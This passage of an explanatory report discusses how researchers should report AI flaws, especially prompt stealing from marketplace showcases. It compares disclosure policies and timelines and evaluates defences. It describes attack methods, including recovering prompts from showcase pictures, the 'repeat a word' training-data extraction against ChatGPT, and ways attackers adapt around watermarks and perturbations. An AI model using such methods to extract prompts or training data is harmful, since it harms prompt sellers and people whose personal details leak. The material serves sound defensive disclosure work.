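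Prompt stealing would fall outside Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability, even though an attacker can exploit it against sellers. The main obstacle is the third condition, because nobody has a specific repair that hides the prompt while keeping the showcase informative. "Behavioural flaw" is also an awkward label, because the model is following the prompt.

Transluce's questions about behavioural flaws lead to a sensible answer here, despite the label. Sellers benefit from knowing that showcases can reveal prompts, and a general warning gives attackers little beyond what is already in earlier papers. But a researcher who develops a new tool that makes the attack much easier should tell the marketplace about it first, even if no complete fix exists, because the company may still be able to limit the damage.

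### What the European standard requires

Companies that deploy AI in Europe now have a published benchmark for handling such reports, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223. ETSI, a European standards body, adopted it on December 8, 2025, and gave national standards bodies until September 30, 2026, to publish or endorse it.

The standard requires developers and operators of AI systems to publish a "clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy". In the study by Piao and colleagues, 96 vendors had no reporting channel, and they would fall short unless they have since added one. But the provision does not specify which flaws the policy must cover or whether the company must pay for reports. A company could apparently meet the requirement with a policy that excludes jailbreaks and prompt stealing.

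Another provision of the ETSI standard is more useful to a researcher whose finding has no patch. If developers cannot resolve an AI security threat, they must tell the operators who run the system, and the operators must tell its users. The standard recommends that these notices describe the risk, its possible effects and what people can do about it. It also requires developers to have contingency plans for security risks that they cannot remove with an update. ETSI therefore expects a response even to an unfixable threat, which Transluce's third condition would exclude from the security category.

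The standard's protection for secrets is weaker. It recommends, but does not require ("should" rather than "shall"), that developers check whether a model's outputs let users reverse-engineer non-public aspects of the model or its training data. The provision does not mention prompts, although the standard defines system prompts elsewhere, so it is unclear whether a GPT's hidden instructions count as part of the model.

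It is also unclear how much of this applies to prompt marketplaces. PromptBase would count as an operator if it deploys an AI model within its service, but a page that only sells text may not be an AI system. The definition of a developer includes individuals who adapt an AI system, which could cover a hobbyist who builds a GPT. Expecting that person to publish a disclosure policy seems excessive, though a contact address would help.

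ETSI's standard is not a law, but Woolslayer (2026), in *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, predicts that it will influence audits, purchasing decisions and what regulators expect. Woolslayer has a stake in this forecast as policy counsel at HackerOne, which sells the disclosure and testing services that companies might buy to comply. For now, a researcher can cite the standard to a company with no reporting channel, but probably cannot force it to create one.

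### When a company refuses a report

A reply of "out of scope" means the company will not handle the flaw through that programme, not that the flaw is harmless or that the researcher was wrong to report it. The company may want the report sent elsewhere, as Anthropic does with jailbreaks, and OpenAI's staff may move reports between its safety and security bounties. The researcher should ask which rule led to the refusal and whether another team will take the report.

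Rewriting the report around the harm may also help. A busy reviewer may dismiss "I can infer prompts from showcases" because it describes only a technique. A clearer version is "Anyone can obtain a working substitute for these ten paid prompts for less than a dollar", which shows the loss to the marketplace and its sellers. The new wording must be true, because a researcher who calls an inference attack a server breach to get it into scope will lose credibility when the company checks.

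Before testing further, the researcher should find out whether the refusal affects any legal protection. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its bounty policy, but that policy covers vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code, so it is uncertain how far the promise protects someone who studies an excluded behaviour. The company's invitation to email jailbreaks suggests that it welcomes the reports, but falls short of a promise not to take legal action over the testing behind them.

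A company's refusal to treat a finding as a vulnerability may not end the researcher's duty of confidentiality. Anthropic asks researchers not to disclose a vulnerability until they have written confirmation from the company. If Anthropic decides that a finding is not a vulnerability, the researcher can reasonably argue that this rule no longer applies. Asking Anthropic to confirm this in writing is still safer, and anyone who has signed a non-disclosure agreement needs to check its terms separately.

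The report may be more useful to prompt authors, who can change their showcases whatever PromptBase decides, or to a GPT's developer, who can remove a secret from its system prompt. Third-party bounty programmes offer little for this kind of work. 0DIN, which rewards reports about other companies' models, lists $100 for making a model reveal its system prompt and $15,000 for extracting its weights. Its description of prompt extraction fits prompt leaking better than prompt stealing, and it marks the category as not applicable for some models, including Amazon's Rufus.

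If the company will not act through any channel, the researcher has less reason to delay a general warning, because no fix is coming. The paper should then say that the company received the report and declined it as out of scope, and give any reason the company offered. Writing only that the flaw was "responsibly disclosed" would leave prompt authors thinking someone was working on a fix.

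## When to report a flaw and to whom

Once a company has accepted a report, the researcher usually keeps the flaw private for a while before publishing. Someone has to decide how long to wait and who else to tell in the meantime. For prompt stealing, the people to tell could include several marketplaces, the AI vendors whose models produced the outputs, and thousands of sellers.

### The case for waiting

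Waiting has a cost, because it keeps a warning from people who could have used it. The argument for doing it anyway has three premises:

1. The provider can fix the flaw before the wait ends.
2. Nobody else is likely to find it in the meantime.
3. The people at risk could not protect themselves if they knew.

If all three are true, early publication helps attackers and hardly anyone else. If one is false, the researcher should probably publish sooner, or warn some people before others.

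Ordinary software bugs come closest to fitting the argument, because the provider controls the code and a customer who hears about a bug can often do little except stop using the product. But fixes can be slow. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 bugs that its Claude models helped find in 680 open-source projects, and it knew of patches for 629, about 12%. Some of those reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have fixed bugs without Anthropic noticing, so the 12% doesn't measure how often maintainers miss deadlines. Still, a researcher can't assume that a fix will arrive in time.

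Somebody else is also more likely to find the same bug than in the past. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. A team called Calif found one of them with an OpenAI model, and the security company Wiz independently found both. Suppose that someone else has a 10% chance of finding a given bug in any 30-day period. Over 90 days, the chance is 27%. If better tools raise the 30-day chance to 30%, the 90-day chance is 66%, so a researcher who waits that long to report the bug is probably no longer the only one who knows about it.

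Rediscovery weakens the case for waiting but doesn't justify publishing by itself. If the bug is still unfixed, publishing reveals it to every attacker at once. A shorter wait reduces harm only if it makes the provider fix the bug faster or lets users protect themselves.

The argument for waiting applies less well to a transferable jailbreak, which gets past the safeguards of several vendors' models. Each vendor may be able to block the exact wording quickly, but the underlying weakness often remains, and the public stays exposed until the slowest vendor has acted. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, cannot recall the copies already in circulation. Other people may well find the jailbreak too, since many users look for jailbreaks and post them online. The best reason to wait is that the people a jailbreak might hurt, such as the targets of a scam, can do very little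 to protect themselves if they learn that it exists. A short wait gives every vendor time to block the known wording, but extending it for a vendor that hopes to solve jailbreaks in general has little benefit.

Prompt stealing fits all three premises least well. Nobody has a complete fix, published papers already describe the basic attack, and sellers can protect themselves to some extent. After Shen and colleagues reported their findings, PromptBase launched a watermark editor for sellers' showcase pictures. Zhao and colleagues later tested similar measures against their tool, Prometheus. A repeated text watermark cut its success rate from 62.5% to 41.7%, while a puzzle pattern over the picture cut it only to 61.1%. On a text listing, a seller could replace the displayed input and output with a less revealing example.

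A seller can also withdraw the showcase. This stops new attackers from using it, but not anyone who has already saved a copy, and it probably reduces sales. Some sellers will accept the risk of leaving it up, but they can only make that decision if someone tells them about the risk. Keeping quiet for three months would leave them exposed while everyone waited for a fix that doesn't exist. A researcher may still have good reason to hold back a new tool that makes the attack much cheaper or more accurate, because others might take months to build one.

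Application developers can sometimes act on a report before the platform does. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 1,200 applications on six platforms. Depending on the platform, between 81% and 93.5% of the applications leaked their prompts. Access secrets, such as a travel planner's key to a mapping service, appeared in 1.6% of the leaked prompts. All six platforms acknowledged the reports, but none had an effective remedy. Yang, Zeng and colleagues sensibly told developers as well, since a developer who learns about an exposed key can replace it the same day.

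### How long the windows last

The customary disclosure window for software is 90 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, has followed a version of it since 2021, with up to 30 extra days for users to install the patch. In November 2026, Silvanovich announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team would drop the extra days and publish each flaw 90 days after reporting it. The window will shrink to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 on January 3, 2028.

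Project Zero will publish on schedule whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw. It makes exceptions for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, for details that others have published, and for vendors that ask for publication. It dropped the extra time because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. The reduction is gradual because vendors warned that a sudden cut would expose unfixed flaws while they were still improving their processes. They also feared that staff would rush to fix Project Zero's bugs ahead of more serious ones, or give up on deadlines they could not meet.

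When Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, finds a security vulnerability in a publicly available system, it generally discloses the flaw publicly within 60 days of notifying the developer. It waits longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. It sets no fixed waiting period for behavioural flaws, which would probably include prompt stealing.

Transluce may give no advance notice to a developer that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This protects evaluators and gives companies a reason to adopt a decent policy. But it also hurts the company's users, who had no say in its policy and lose the time in which a fix might have protected them. The exception could also apply widely, since many AI vendors have no reporting channel. A researcher who fears retaliation could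 instead ask a coordinator to pass on the report, which would give the company a chance to fix the flaw.

Transluce makes another exception for binding agreements. An evaluator may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement to get privileged access to a system, and the agreement's terms can prevent Transluce from following the 60-day rule. Transluce promises to keep to the spirit of its policy as far as the agreement allows, but the company under evaluation can still influence the publication date. An evaluator should therefore settle the date before signing, while it can still refuse, and tell readers afterwards that an agreement applied.

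Anthropic is making the largest immediate cut to its disclosure window. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reduces the window from 90 days to 30 for bugs of high or critical severity and to 45 for all others, starting with reports that Anthropic sends on or after January 1, 2027. Anthropic argues that a bug one AI model can find is increasingly likely to be found by someone using another. It says it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no figures. It also argues that models can help maintainers write fixes faster.

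The second argument is harder to accept. Anthropic has high- and critical-severity reports that are more than 90 days old and still unpublished, and it is giving those maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that these flaws have already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. Anthropic tries to make the shorter window bearable by including a patch or mitigation with its reports where it can, agreeing on a pace before sending many findings to one project, and negotiating a separate timetable for software that is hard to update.

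Anthropic and Project Zero also disagree about severity. Silvanovich argues that severity should not affect the disclosure window, because it changes how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic gives maintainers less time for the worst bugs. Both positions have a weakness, because a severe bug does more harm if an attacker finds it, which favours a faster fix, but also does more harm if it is published without a fix.

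Anthropic's shorter window comes from its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which covers bugs that the company finds in other people's software. The policy generally does not cover reports that outsiders send to Anthropic, so the window is not a promise about Claude. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) similarly covers flaws that OpenAI finds elsewhere.

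Anthropic sets no fixed date for publishing a bug found in its own systems, though it gives other organisations 30 or 45 days. Under its bug bounty terms, the company promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, and the researcher must wait for written confirmation before telling anyone else. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. A researcher would be wise to propose a date in the first email.

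### One report date, several deadlines

Suppose that someone reports a flaw on March 1, 2027, when all these policies will be in force. If no patch appears, the main dates are:

- **March 8 (day 7):** Anthropic's target for a bug that attackers are already exploiting.
- **March 16 (day 15):** Anthropic aims to contact an outside coordinator if the maintainer has not replied.
- **March 31 (day 30):** Anthropic's deadline for a high- or critical-severity bug. A maintainer who is making progress may get until April 14.
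- **April 15 (day 45):** Anthropic's deadline for other bugs, or April 29 with the same extension.
- **April 30 (day 60):** Transluce's usual limit for a security vulnerability, and Project Zero's publication date.
- **May 30 (day 90):** The end of the customary window.

If the maintainer released a patch on March 20, Anthropic could announce the bug then but would generally wait until April 19 to publish the full technical details, so that users had time to install the patch. Project Zero would still publish on April 30 unless the vendor asked for an earlier date.

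None of these policies binds an independent academic, who can choose any of their deadlines or none. Peer review often takes longer than 90 days, so a researcher who reports a flaw on the day they submit a paper can usually give the vendor the full 90 days without delaying publication, provided they don't post a preprint first.

### The 90-day wait for ChatGPT

A 2023 attack on ChatGPT is a good test of the customary disclosure window because the researchers published their dates. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that asking the chatbot to repeat a word endlessly could make it print passages from its training data. They recovered more than ten thousand examples for about $200. Some of the output included real people's contact details.

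The researchers who extracted training data from ChatGPT reported the flaw to OpenAI on August 30 and published on November 28, 90 days later. Their paper dates the discovery to July 11, 50 days before the report. Their blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, explains that they had only noticed some strange behaviour in July while working on something else. They did not recognise the text as training data until July 31, 30 days before they sent OpenAI a draft of the paper.

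A month spent on analysis and writing before reporting a flaw was short compared with a 90-day disclosure window, but it would be as long as Anthropic's new window for serious bugs. Disclosure policies start the window on the day of the report, so none of them limits how long a researcher can wait to report a finding. Researchers could avoid most of that delay by sending a short first message and the full paper later.

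The assumption that nobody else would find the flaw was already wrong by the time of the report. In early August, several other people independently discovered the same trick, and at least one posted about it publicly. Like Nasr and colleagues at first, they did not realise that the model was repeating its training data. The behaviour was therefore already public, and the private report kept only its meaning confidential. The same could easily happen with prompts, where a hobbyist might notice that a chatbot guesses them well without realising what that means for sellers.

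The people at risk could not have protected themselves, because they had no way to remove details such as a phone number from the model. This is a strong reason to let OpenAI act first. OpenAI could block the attack but could not quickly fix the underlying problem. According to the blog post, a filter can reject requests to repeat a word, but the data is still memorized in the model, and a different attack might extract it. Another 90 days would probably not have been enough to fix this.

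404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* reports that ChatGPT refused the request when tested after the attack was published. But The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* reports still triggering the flaw in a version of the model on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The researchers' blog post lists OpenAI and the makers of five open models among those who received early drafts, and does not mention Microsoft. OpenAI may have passed the warning on. If it did not, the researchers waited long enough but should have notified more companies. Transluce's policy allows for this case by letting it also share details of a transferable flaw with platforms that host the affected system.

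### When many organisations need to know

A researcher whose attack works on five services may have to find five contacts, fill in five forms and agree on a publication date with five companies. To reduce this work, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard report for AI flaws, with agreed rules of engagement for researchers; disclosure programmes run by AI companies, with a broad scope and a safe harbor; and shared infrastructure to distribute reports to everyone affected.

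*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, describes what a standard report would contain. It would name the system, give times, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and list the policies the flaw violates. For flaws in a model's outputs, it would also state how often they occur. This measurement suits prompt stealing well, because a marketplace can learn much more from a success rate than from one striking example.

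Under the proposal, a company would promise not to take legal action unless it had evidence that a researcher had broken the rules of engagement, which set out how researchers may test a system. That is better for researchers than a policy like Anthropic's, in which the company alone decides who acted in good faith.

The most ambitious part of the plan is a Disclosure Coordination Center. A researcher would send it one report, and its staff would pass the report to model developers, hosting services, app developers, government agencies and anyone else who could help. The public would be told after a delay, and for sensitive flaws the centre would set the length of the delay and handle requests to extend it. A graduate student would then not have to negotiate dates with several companies' lawyers. But the centre could only recommend a date unless the companies and researchers agreed in advance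 to follow its decisions.

### FLARE-AI

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a reporting tool that carries out part of this plan. They first surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by AI companies, security agencies and public databases. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine had a route to public disclosure, and eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations. But the researchers found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors.

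The count of three systems that offer anonymity may already be out of date, because Anthropic has since closed one of them, its disclosure form. The replacement, Anthropic's bug bounty, requires researchers to create test accounts with an email address tied to their HackerOne username. Researchers can perhaps use a pseudonym, but that protects them less than anonymity would.

The forms also asked for very different amounts of information. OpenAI's form on the bug bounty site Bugcrowd had 7 fields, while one from MITRE, a US research organisation, had 53. Only two systems asked whether the researcher had published the flaw or planned to. This omission is strange because a company can't tell which report is urgent without knowing the publication date.

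Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI companies, universities and security bodies. None were prompt sellers or came from a prompt marketplace. Researchers wanted a short form, and the people who receive reports wanted more detail. The finished form requires six fields and offers up to 30.

FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form stops and directs the person to the proper authorities. The other answers determine which questions come next. The tool then produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the systems and kinds of harm in the report. The researcher chooses among them, and FLARE-AI sends the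 report by email or directly into their systems. Developers can receive the full technical details, while public databases get only what is safe to publish.

By default, FLARE-AI doesn't store reports, and a researcher can download the file and send it privately. This makes it a less tempting target for hackers than a central archive of unfixed flaws. But it also means that there is nobody to settle disputes about the publication date, which the proposed centre would do. The team has not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

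It also relies on the researcher to name every affected system. The paper's sample report describes the production-model attack by Carlini and colleagues and lists two destinations, OpenAI and a general flaw database. The report is only an illustration, but Carlini and colleagues actually told every service they knew was vulnerable.

### Reporting an attack on prompt marketplaces

Suppose a researcher has built a tool that recovers image prompts from showcases more cheaply than earlier tools and works on PromptBase and two smaller sites. The researcher has tested it on 60 prompts, and there is no sign that anyone else is using it. On the FLARE-AI form, the researcher would answer that no harm has occurred yet but that someone could exploit the flaw, so the form would classify the flaw as a vulnerability.

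The automatic suggestions would then be somewhat unhelpful. FLARE-AI identifies recipients largely by AI system, so it would suggest the companies behind the image models, which can do the least about a showcase. Its recipients are AI developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases, so the researcher would probably have to contact the marketplaces and sellers separately. With a report date of March 1, 2027, a reasonable plan would be:

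| Date | Recipient | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | All three marketplaces | The method, its cost and success rate, and results for their own listings |
| March 1 | Sellers of the 60 tested prompts | How much of their own prompt the tool recovered, and how to make the showcase less revealing |
| March 8 | All other sellers, through the marketplaces | A general warning and the same advice |
| March 8 | AI vendors whose models made the pictures | A summary, with more on request |
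| March 16 | A coordinator, if a marketplace has not replied | The full report and a request to make contact |
| April 30 | The public | The paper |
| After April 30 | Flaw databases | A short entry based on the paper |

The marketplaces and the 60 sellers are told about the flaw on the same day because only a marketplace can change how it displays every listing, while a seller can take down one showcase within minutes. Telling only the marketplace would also leave the decision to a company that may lose commission if sellers hide their best examples.

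The other sellers get the warning a week later, which gives the marketplaces time to prepare advice and answer questions. If a marketplace refuses to pass on the warning, the researcher can publish it without describing the new tool. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) cautions against vague teasers because they invite people to look for the flaw. A message such as "We can steal your prompts, details in April" would do that. A useful warning tells sellers what to change and leaves out anything that would help an attacker build the tool.

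Waiting until April 30 gives the marketplaces time to limit the size of showcase pictures or improve their watermarks. If all three say in March that they plan no changes, the researcher has little reason to wait. If someone starts selling prompts recovered with a similar tool, the general warning should go out at once. The researcher should decide separately how much of the method to include in the paper.

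### Wide notice and the risk of leaks

Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each has a probability $q$ of leaking and they act independently, the probability that at least one of $n$ recipients leaks is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

If each recipient has a 1% chance of making the message public, the chance that at least one does so is about 5% for five recipients, 39% for 50 and over 99% for 500. The real numbers are unknown, and recipients who work together do not act independently. But a researcher who writes to hundreds of sellers should expect the message to become public and include only what they would be willing to publish that day.

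For prompt stealing, little is lost this way, because a leaked general warning does hardly any harm. Only the three marketplaces need to know how the new tool works. Details of a software flaw are harder to share in stages. According to Zorz, OpenAI warned that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability" when it proposed a process for critical flaws in widely used software.

Under OpenAI's proposal, maintainers would decide who gets early notice by asking what an organisation protects, how long it needs to act and whether it can handle sensitive information. Each recipient would get only the detail it needs for its job. These criteria are sensible, and OpenAI wants the same ones to apply to comparable organisations, but the last one favours large companies with security teams. OpenAI has asked for advice on how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of leaks.

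Anthropic faced a similar problem with Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to a powerful model for finding flaws in their software. According to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*, confidentiality agreements that the roughly 50 partners had requested originally restricted what they could share. Anthropic later let partners share findings with security teams at other companies and with the public. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that regulators had privately pressed for findings to be shared outside the programme, which excluded most financial supervisors.

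Reporting a flaw only to large vendors is unfair to everyone who depends on a small one. If PromptBase hears about an attack in March and a smaller marketplace reads about it in April, PromptBase has about a month's head start in protecting its sellers. Attackers will probably move to the marketplace that hasn't fixed the flaw. The larger company also gains an unearned commercial advantage. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this problem in their own tool, since large organisations can connect their systems to it more easily.

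In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks anyone who finds a vulnerability in several AI services to report it to each one separately, and promises never to restrict reports about other services. The policy also forbids telling third parties about the flaw in Anthropic's own systems without the company's written notice. A researcher can follow both rules by testing each service separately and telling each company only what happened on its own service.

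A small marketplace may have no security staff and no private reporting address, so sending it a working attack could be reckless. Researchers can still send it instructions for reducing the risk on the same day they send them to PromptBase. The owner doesn't need the tool's code to understand that full-size, unmarked showcase pictures are the easiest to copy from.

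## Sharing fixes with providers and prompt authors

All four papers on prompt stealing test defences, but none works reliably. Some defences make theft harder, while others only help an author show afterwards that it happened. A provider whose showcases reveal prompts needs to know which kind of defence it is getting and how easily an attacker could get around it.

### What a mitigation report contains

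A mitigation report proposes a change and gives the provider enough information to decide whether to make it. It should cover:

- the change itself
- who can make it
- what it costs, including lost sales and less attractive showcases
- which attack the researchers tested it against, and the result
- how it fails when an attacker adapts

The last item is easy to leave out, but it often determines whether the change is worth making. An attacker can switch to another free model in minutes, while a marketplace may have to reprocess every picture on its site. The table lists practical details of the main defences.

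| Defence | Tested by | Who can apply it | Main cost | How an attacker could adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking words in a sample text | Yang and colleagues | Marketplace | Buyers struggle to read the sample | Fill in the gaps first (untested) |
| Repeating visible text across a picture | Zhao and colleagues | Seller, if the marketplace provides a tool | A less attractive picture | Remove the text first (untested) |
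| Invisible changes that hide artists' names | Shen and colleagues | Anyone with a copy of the attacker's model | Computing time | Retrain on protected pictures |
| Invisible changes that confuse captioning | Zhao and colleagues | Anyone who knows which models the attacker uses | Computing time | Use another captioning model |
| Invisible changes that hide valuable modifiers | Deng and colleagues | Seller, before uploading | Computing time | Retrain on protected pictures |
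| Detecting a protected style in suspect pictures | Deng and colleagues | Seller or marketplace, after a theft | Possible false accusations | Train the attack to avoid the detector |

Sellers may not be allowed to apply some of these defences themselves. Deng and colleagues expect sellers to alter their pictures before uploading, but PromptBase's submission rules require raw, unfiltered outputs. PromptBase would have to relax that rule or alter the pictures itself after upload.

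### Hiding part of a text

Yang and colleagues tried to make text showcases less revealing by replacing randomly chosen words with asterisks. When they masked half the words, the outputs of the stolen prompts became over 20% less similar to the originals in meaning and syntax, but similarity in structure barely changed.

Yang and colleagues estimated the readability of masked text by its perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts its words. When they masked more than 30% of the words, perplexity rose above 50, which they considered too high for users. A buyer would therefore give up on the sample well before half the words were masked.

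Yang and colleagues do not report how many attacks still succeeded against masked text. Many probably failed at 50% masking, because PRSA's average score for similarity in meaning was only 0.80 without masking, and an attack needed 0.75 to count as a success. They also did not test an attacker who first asks a language model to fill in the gaps, which seems an obvious next step.

In their reports to PromptBase, OpenAI and the other recipients, Yang and colleagues recommended that marketplaces stop displaying full outputs. An excerpt would be easier to read than text masked with asterisks, but Yang and colleagues give no figures for how short it would have to be. They also suggested optimising prompts so that outputs reveal less about them, for example by using soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that a model receives in place of words. Soft prompts might suit an application whose developer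 runs the model, but a PromptBase buyer generally needs words to paste into a chatbot. Yang and colleagues were still investigating both ideas with prompt developers when they published.

### Altering a picture to mislead the attacker's model

Three of the papers protect pictures with adversarial perturbations, small pixel changes that people hardly notice but that cause a model to misread the picture.

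Shen and colleagues designed PromptShield to hide artists' names from PromptStealer, their own attack. It alters a picture until PromptStealer's modifier detector no longer detects the artists but still detects the other modifiers. The match for artists' names fell from 0.49 to 0.06, and raters' scores for how closely the regenerated pictures resembled the originals fell from 4.45 to 1.85 out of 5.

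PromptShield also made the other modifiers easier to steal, and the overall match for modifiers rose from 0.43 to 0.74. Shen and colleagues suggest that the detector could predict the other modifiers better with less information about artists. A simpler explanation is that PromptShield tunes the picture towards the correct list of remaining modifiers, which effectively reveals them to the attacker. That would leave a seller worse off if their prompt depends on lighting or composition. Zhao and colleagues point out that many marketplace prompts name no artist, so PromptShield has no artist modifier to hide in them.

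The defender needs full access to the attacker's detector to calculate the changes, which Shen and colleagues acknowledge is their defence's main weakness. Changes calculated for another tool, CLIP Interrogator, did not work well against PromptStealer. An attacker can also retrain the detector on protected pictures paired with their real prompts. When Shen and colleagues tried this, the raters' score recovered to 4.05.

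Zhao and colleagues' PromptGuard targets two models that their attack, Prometheus, relies on. One writes captions for the picture, and the other matches modifiers to it. PromptGuard looks for an altered picture $\hat{s}$ that both models see as different from the original $s$:

$$\min_{\hat{s}} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(B(s), B(\hat{s})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(C(s), C(\hat{s})\big)$$

$B$ and $C$ are the two models' internal representations of a picture, and the cosine is high when two representations are similar. No pixel value may change by more than 8/255, or about 3% of its range.

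PromptGuard cut Prometheus's success rate from 62.5% to 27.8%. Zhao and colleagues then replaced the captioning model with a larger version, and the success rate rose to 67.9%. The larger model may write better captions, so this result does not show that PromptGuard helped the attacker. The researchers do not report how well the larger model does on unprotected pictures, and the difference between 62.5% and 67.9% is little more than one picture in a test of 24.

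An attacker wouldn't even need to know about PromptGuard to get past it, because anyone who happened to use the larger captioning model would do so by accident. If a share $a$ of attackers used that model and the rest used the smaller one, the average success rate would be

$$27.8\,(1-a) + 67.9\,a \;\text{ percent.}$$

If half the attackers were in each group, the rate would be about 48%, so PromptGuard would still prevent some thefts. But attackers share tools, and one update to a popular tool could move nearly all of them to the larger model.

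Deng and colleagues tried to protect only the modifiers that make a prompt valuable. They discarded the most common 10%, which an attacker could guess, and ranked the rest by their effect on the picture. They also built a version that does not need access to the attacker's model. It generates a second picture from a different prompt and shifts the showcase picture slightly towards it.

Neither version of the defence did much against PromptThief, the researchers' own attack. PromptThief scored 0.53 without a defence and 0.51 to 0.53 with one on Prompt Significance, their combined measure of text and picture similarity. After they retrained it on protected pictures, it scored 0.54. They concluded that an attacker can replace a protected modifier with another phrase of similar meaning.

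A defender can use a visible watermark without guessing which model the attacker uses. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, repeated text cut Prometheus's success rate by a third. Random noise worked little better than the puzzle pattern, leaving the rate at 58.3%. Repeated text is the best of these measures for a marketplace that knows little about its attackers, at least until someone tests it against an attacker who removes the text first.

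### Proving theft afterwards

A method that detects prompt theft can help an author get a copy taken down, and the risk of being caught may deter some people, but the thief still has a working prompt. It also has to meet a higher standard than a preventive measure, because a mistake could lead a marketplace to ban an honest seller.

Yang and colleagues tested PromptCARE, which watermarks a prompt by adding hidden triggers that give its outputs a statistical pattern. They applied it to prompts in six categories and then stole the prompts with PRSA, which writes a new prompt that does the same job. They compared the outputs of the successful copies with the watermark. In this test, a low p-value indicates a clear difference, and a value of at least 0.05 counts as a match. The average p-value was below 0.05 in all six categories, and the highest average was about 0.013. The test did not identify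 the stolen prompts because PRSA's rewriting removed the watermark.

Even a match on this test would be weak evidence of theft, because it means only that the test detected no difference. With too few samples, an innocent seller's prompt could also match.

Deng and colleagues prefer what they call a feature-level watermark. They train a small detector to recognise the visual features that go with the protected modifiers, then run it on suspect pictures. The training procedure they describe adds no mark to the prompt or the picture. The detector was 89% accurate on pictures from PromptThief's stolen prompts and 77% accurate after cropping.

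Deng and colleagues' results contradict their introduction's claim that the watermark is resilient even when attackers adapt. When they trained PromptThief to avoid the detector, detection accuracy fell to 61%. Guessing would score 50% if the test set had equal numbers of pictures with and without the protected features. Their results table does not show how much quality the attacker gave up to avoid detection.

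A provider can't safely combine the two kinds of defence either. When Deng and colleagues added their invisible changes to the showcase pictures, the detector's accuracy fell to 57%. The changes were meant to prevent theft, but they hardly reduced it and made it harder to prove.

They also calculate an upper limit for the detector's rate of false alarms, but only for pictures without the protected features. An honest seller who independently chose the same modifiers would produce pictures with those features, as would a customer who paid for the prompt, so the limit does not cover false accusations against them. A match shows that a picture has a certain style, but not how its maker got the prompt. A marketplace could use a match as a reason to compare listing dates or ask for drafts, but should not ban anyone on a match alone.

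### What providers have adopted

The clearest example of adoption is PromptBase's *Watermark Editor*, which the marketplace announced on April 12, 2023. It lets sellers cover their showcase pictures with a puzzle pattern or repeated text. The watermark is optional, and sellers can adjust its strength and apply it to one listing or all of them. Buyers see a note that the picture is watermarked, and receive the original files without the watermark after paying.

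It is unclear whether Shen and colleagues' report led PromptBase to introduce this editor. They mention the editor immediately after saying that PromptBase acknowledged their findings, which suggests that it did. The first version of their paper had also appeared two months before PromptBase announced the editor, so it may have influenced the decision. But in the announcement, PromptBase blamed tools such as Midjourney's /describe command, which suggests prompts for an uploaded picture, and did not mention the research. Shen and colleagues do not say when they contacted PromptBase, and the editor does not use PromptShield or any other invisible change to the picture.

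PromptBase was fairly candid about the editor's limits. In its announcement, it warned that it was entering "a potentially losing arms race" and that people could get around the watermarks with some effort. The announcement also shows how much appearance matters to a marketplace. PromptBase launched the text option as a trial that it might end if the marks made the site look worse. At the same time, it dropped three-dimensional galleries, launched only a week earlier, because flat ones looked cleaner, even though it believed the 3D version gave some protection. Researchers who propose a defence without showing how the listing will look leave out something PromptBase evidently cares about.

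Shen and colleagues also count two other responses. PromptSea, another marketplace, discusses prompt stealing in its white paper, though this discussion does not itself protect anyone. They also say that Microsoft recognised their attack in its severity classification for AI flaws. Microsoft (2023) did list extracting a system prompt as a type of vulnerability in August 2023. In a version of the classification now on Microsoft's website, however, extracting or reconstructing a service's system prompt "is not considered to be a vulnerability". Neither version includes a defence for showcases.

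The other papers offer even less evidence of adoption. Yang and colleagues describe continuing work with developers but name no defence that anyone has put into use. Zhao and colleagues promised to send mitigation methods to sellers and platforms once a conference had accepted their paper. Deng and colleagues urge platforms to adopt their watermark and keep its code public, but do not report contacting any platform about it. Marketplaces may have made changes without announcing them, and PromptBase said in 2023 that it was researching invisible watermarks. But neither the papers nor PromptBase's announcement shows that any provider has adopted a defence designed by the four research teams.

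### Taking prompts off sale

Because their proposed fixes needed more study, Yang and colleagues recommended temporarily removing high-risk prompts. A prompt's author would earn nothing from it while it was off sale.

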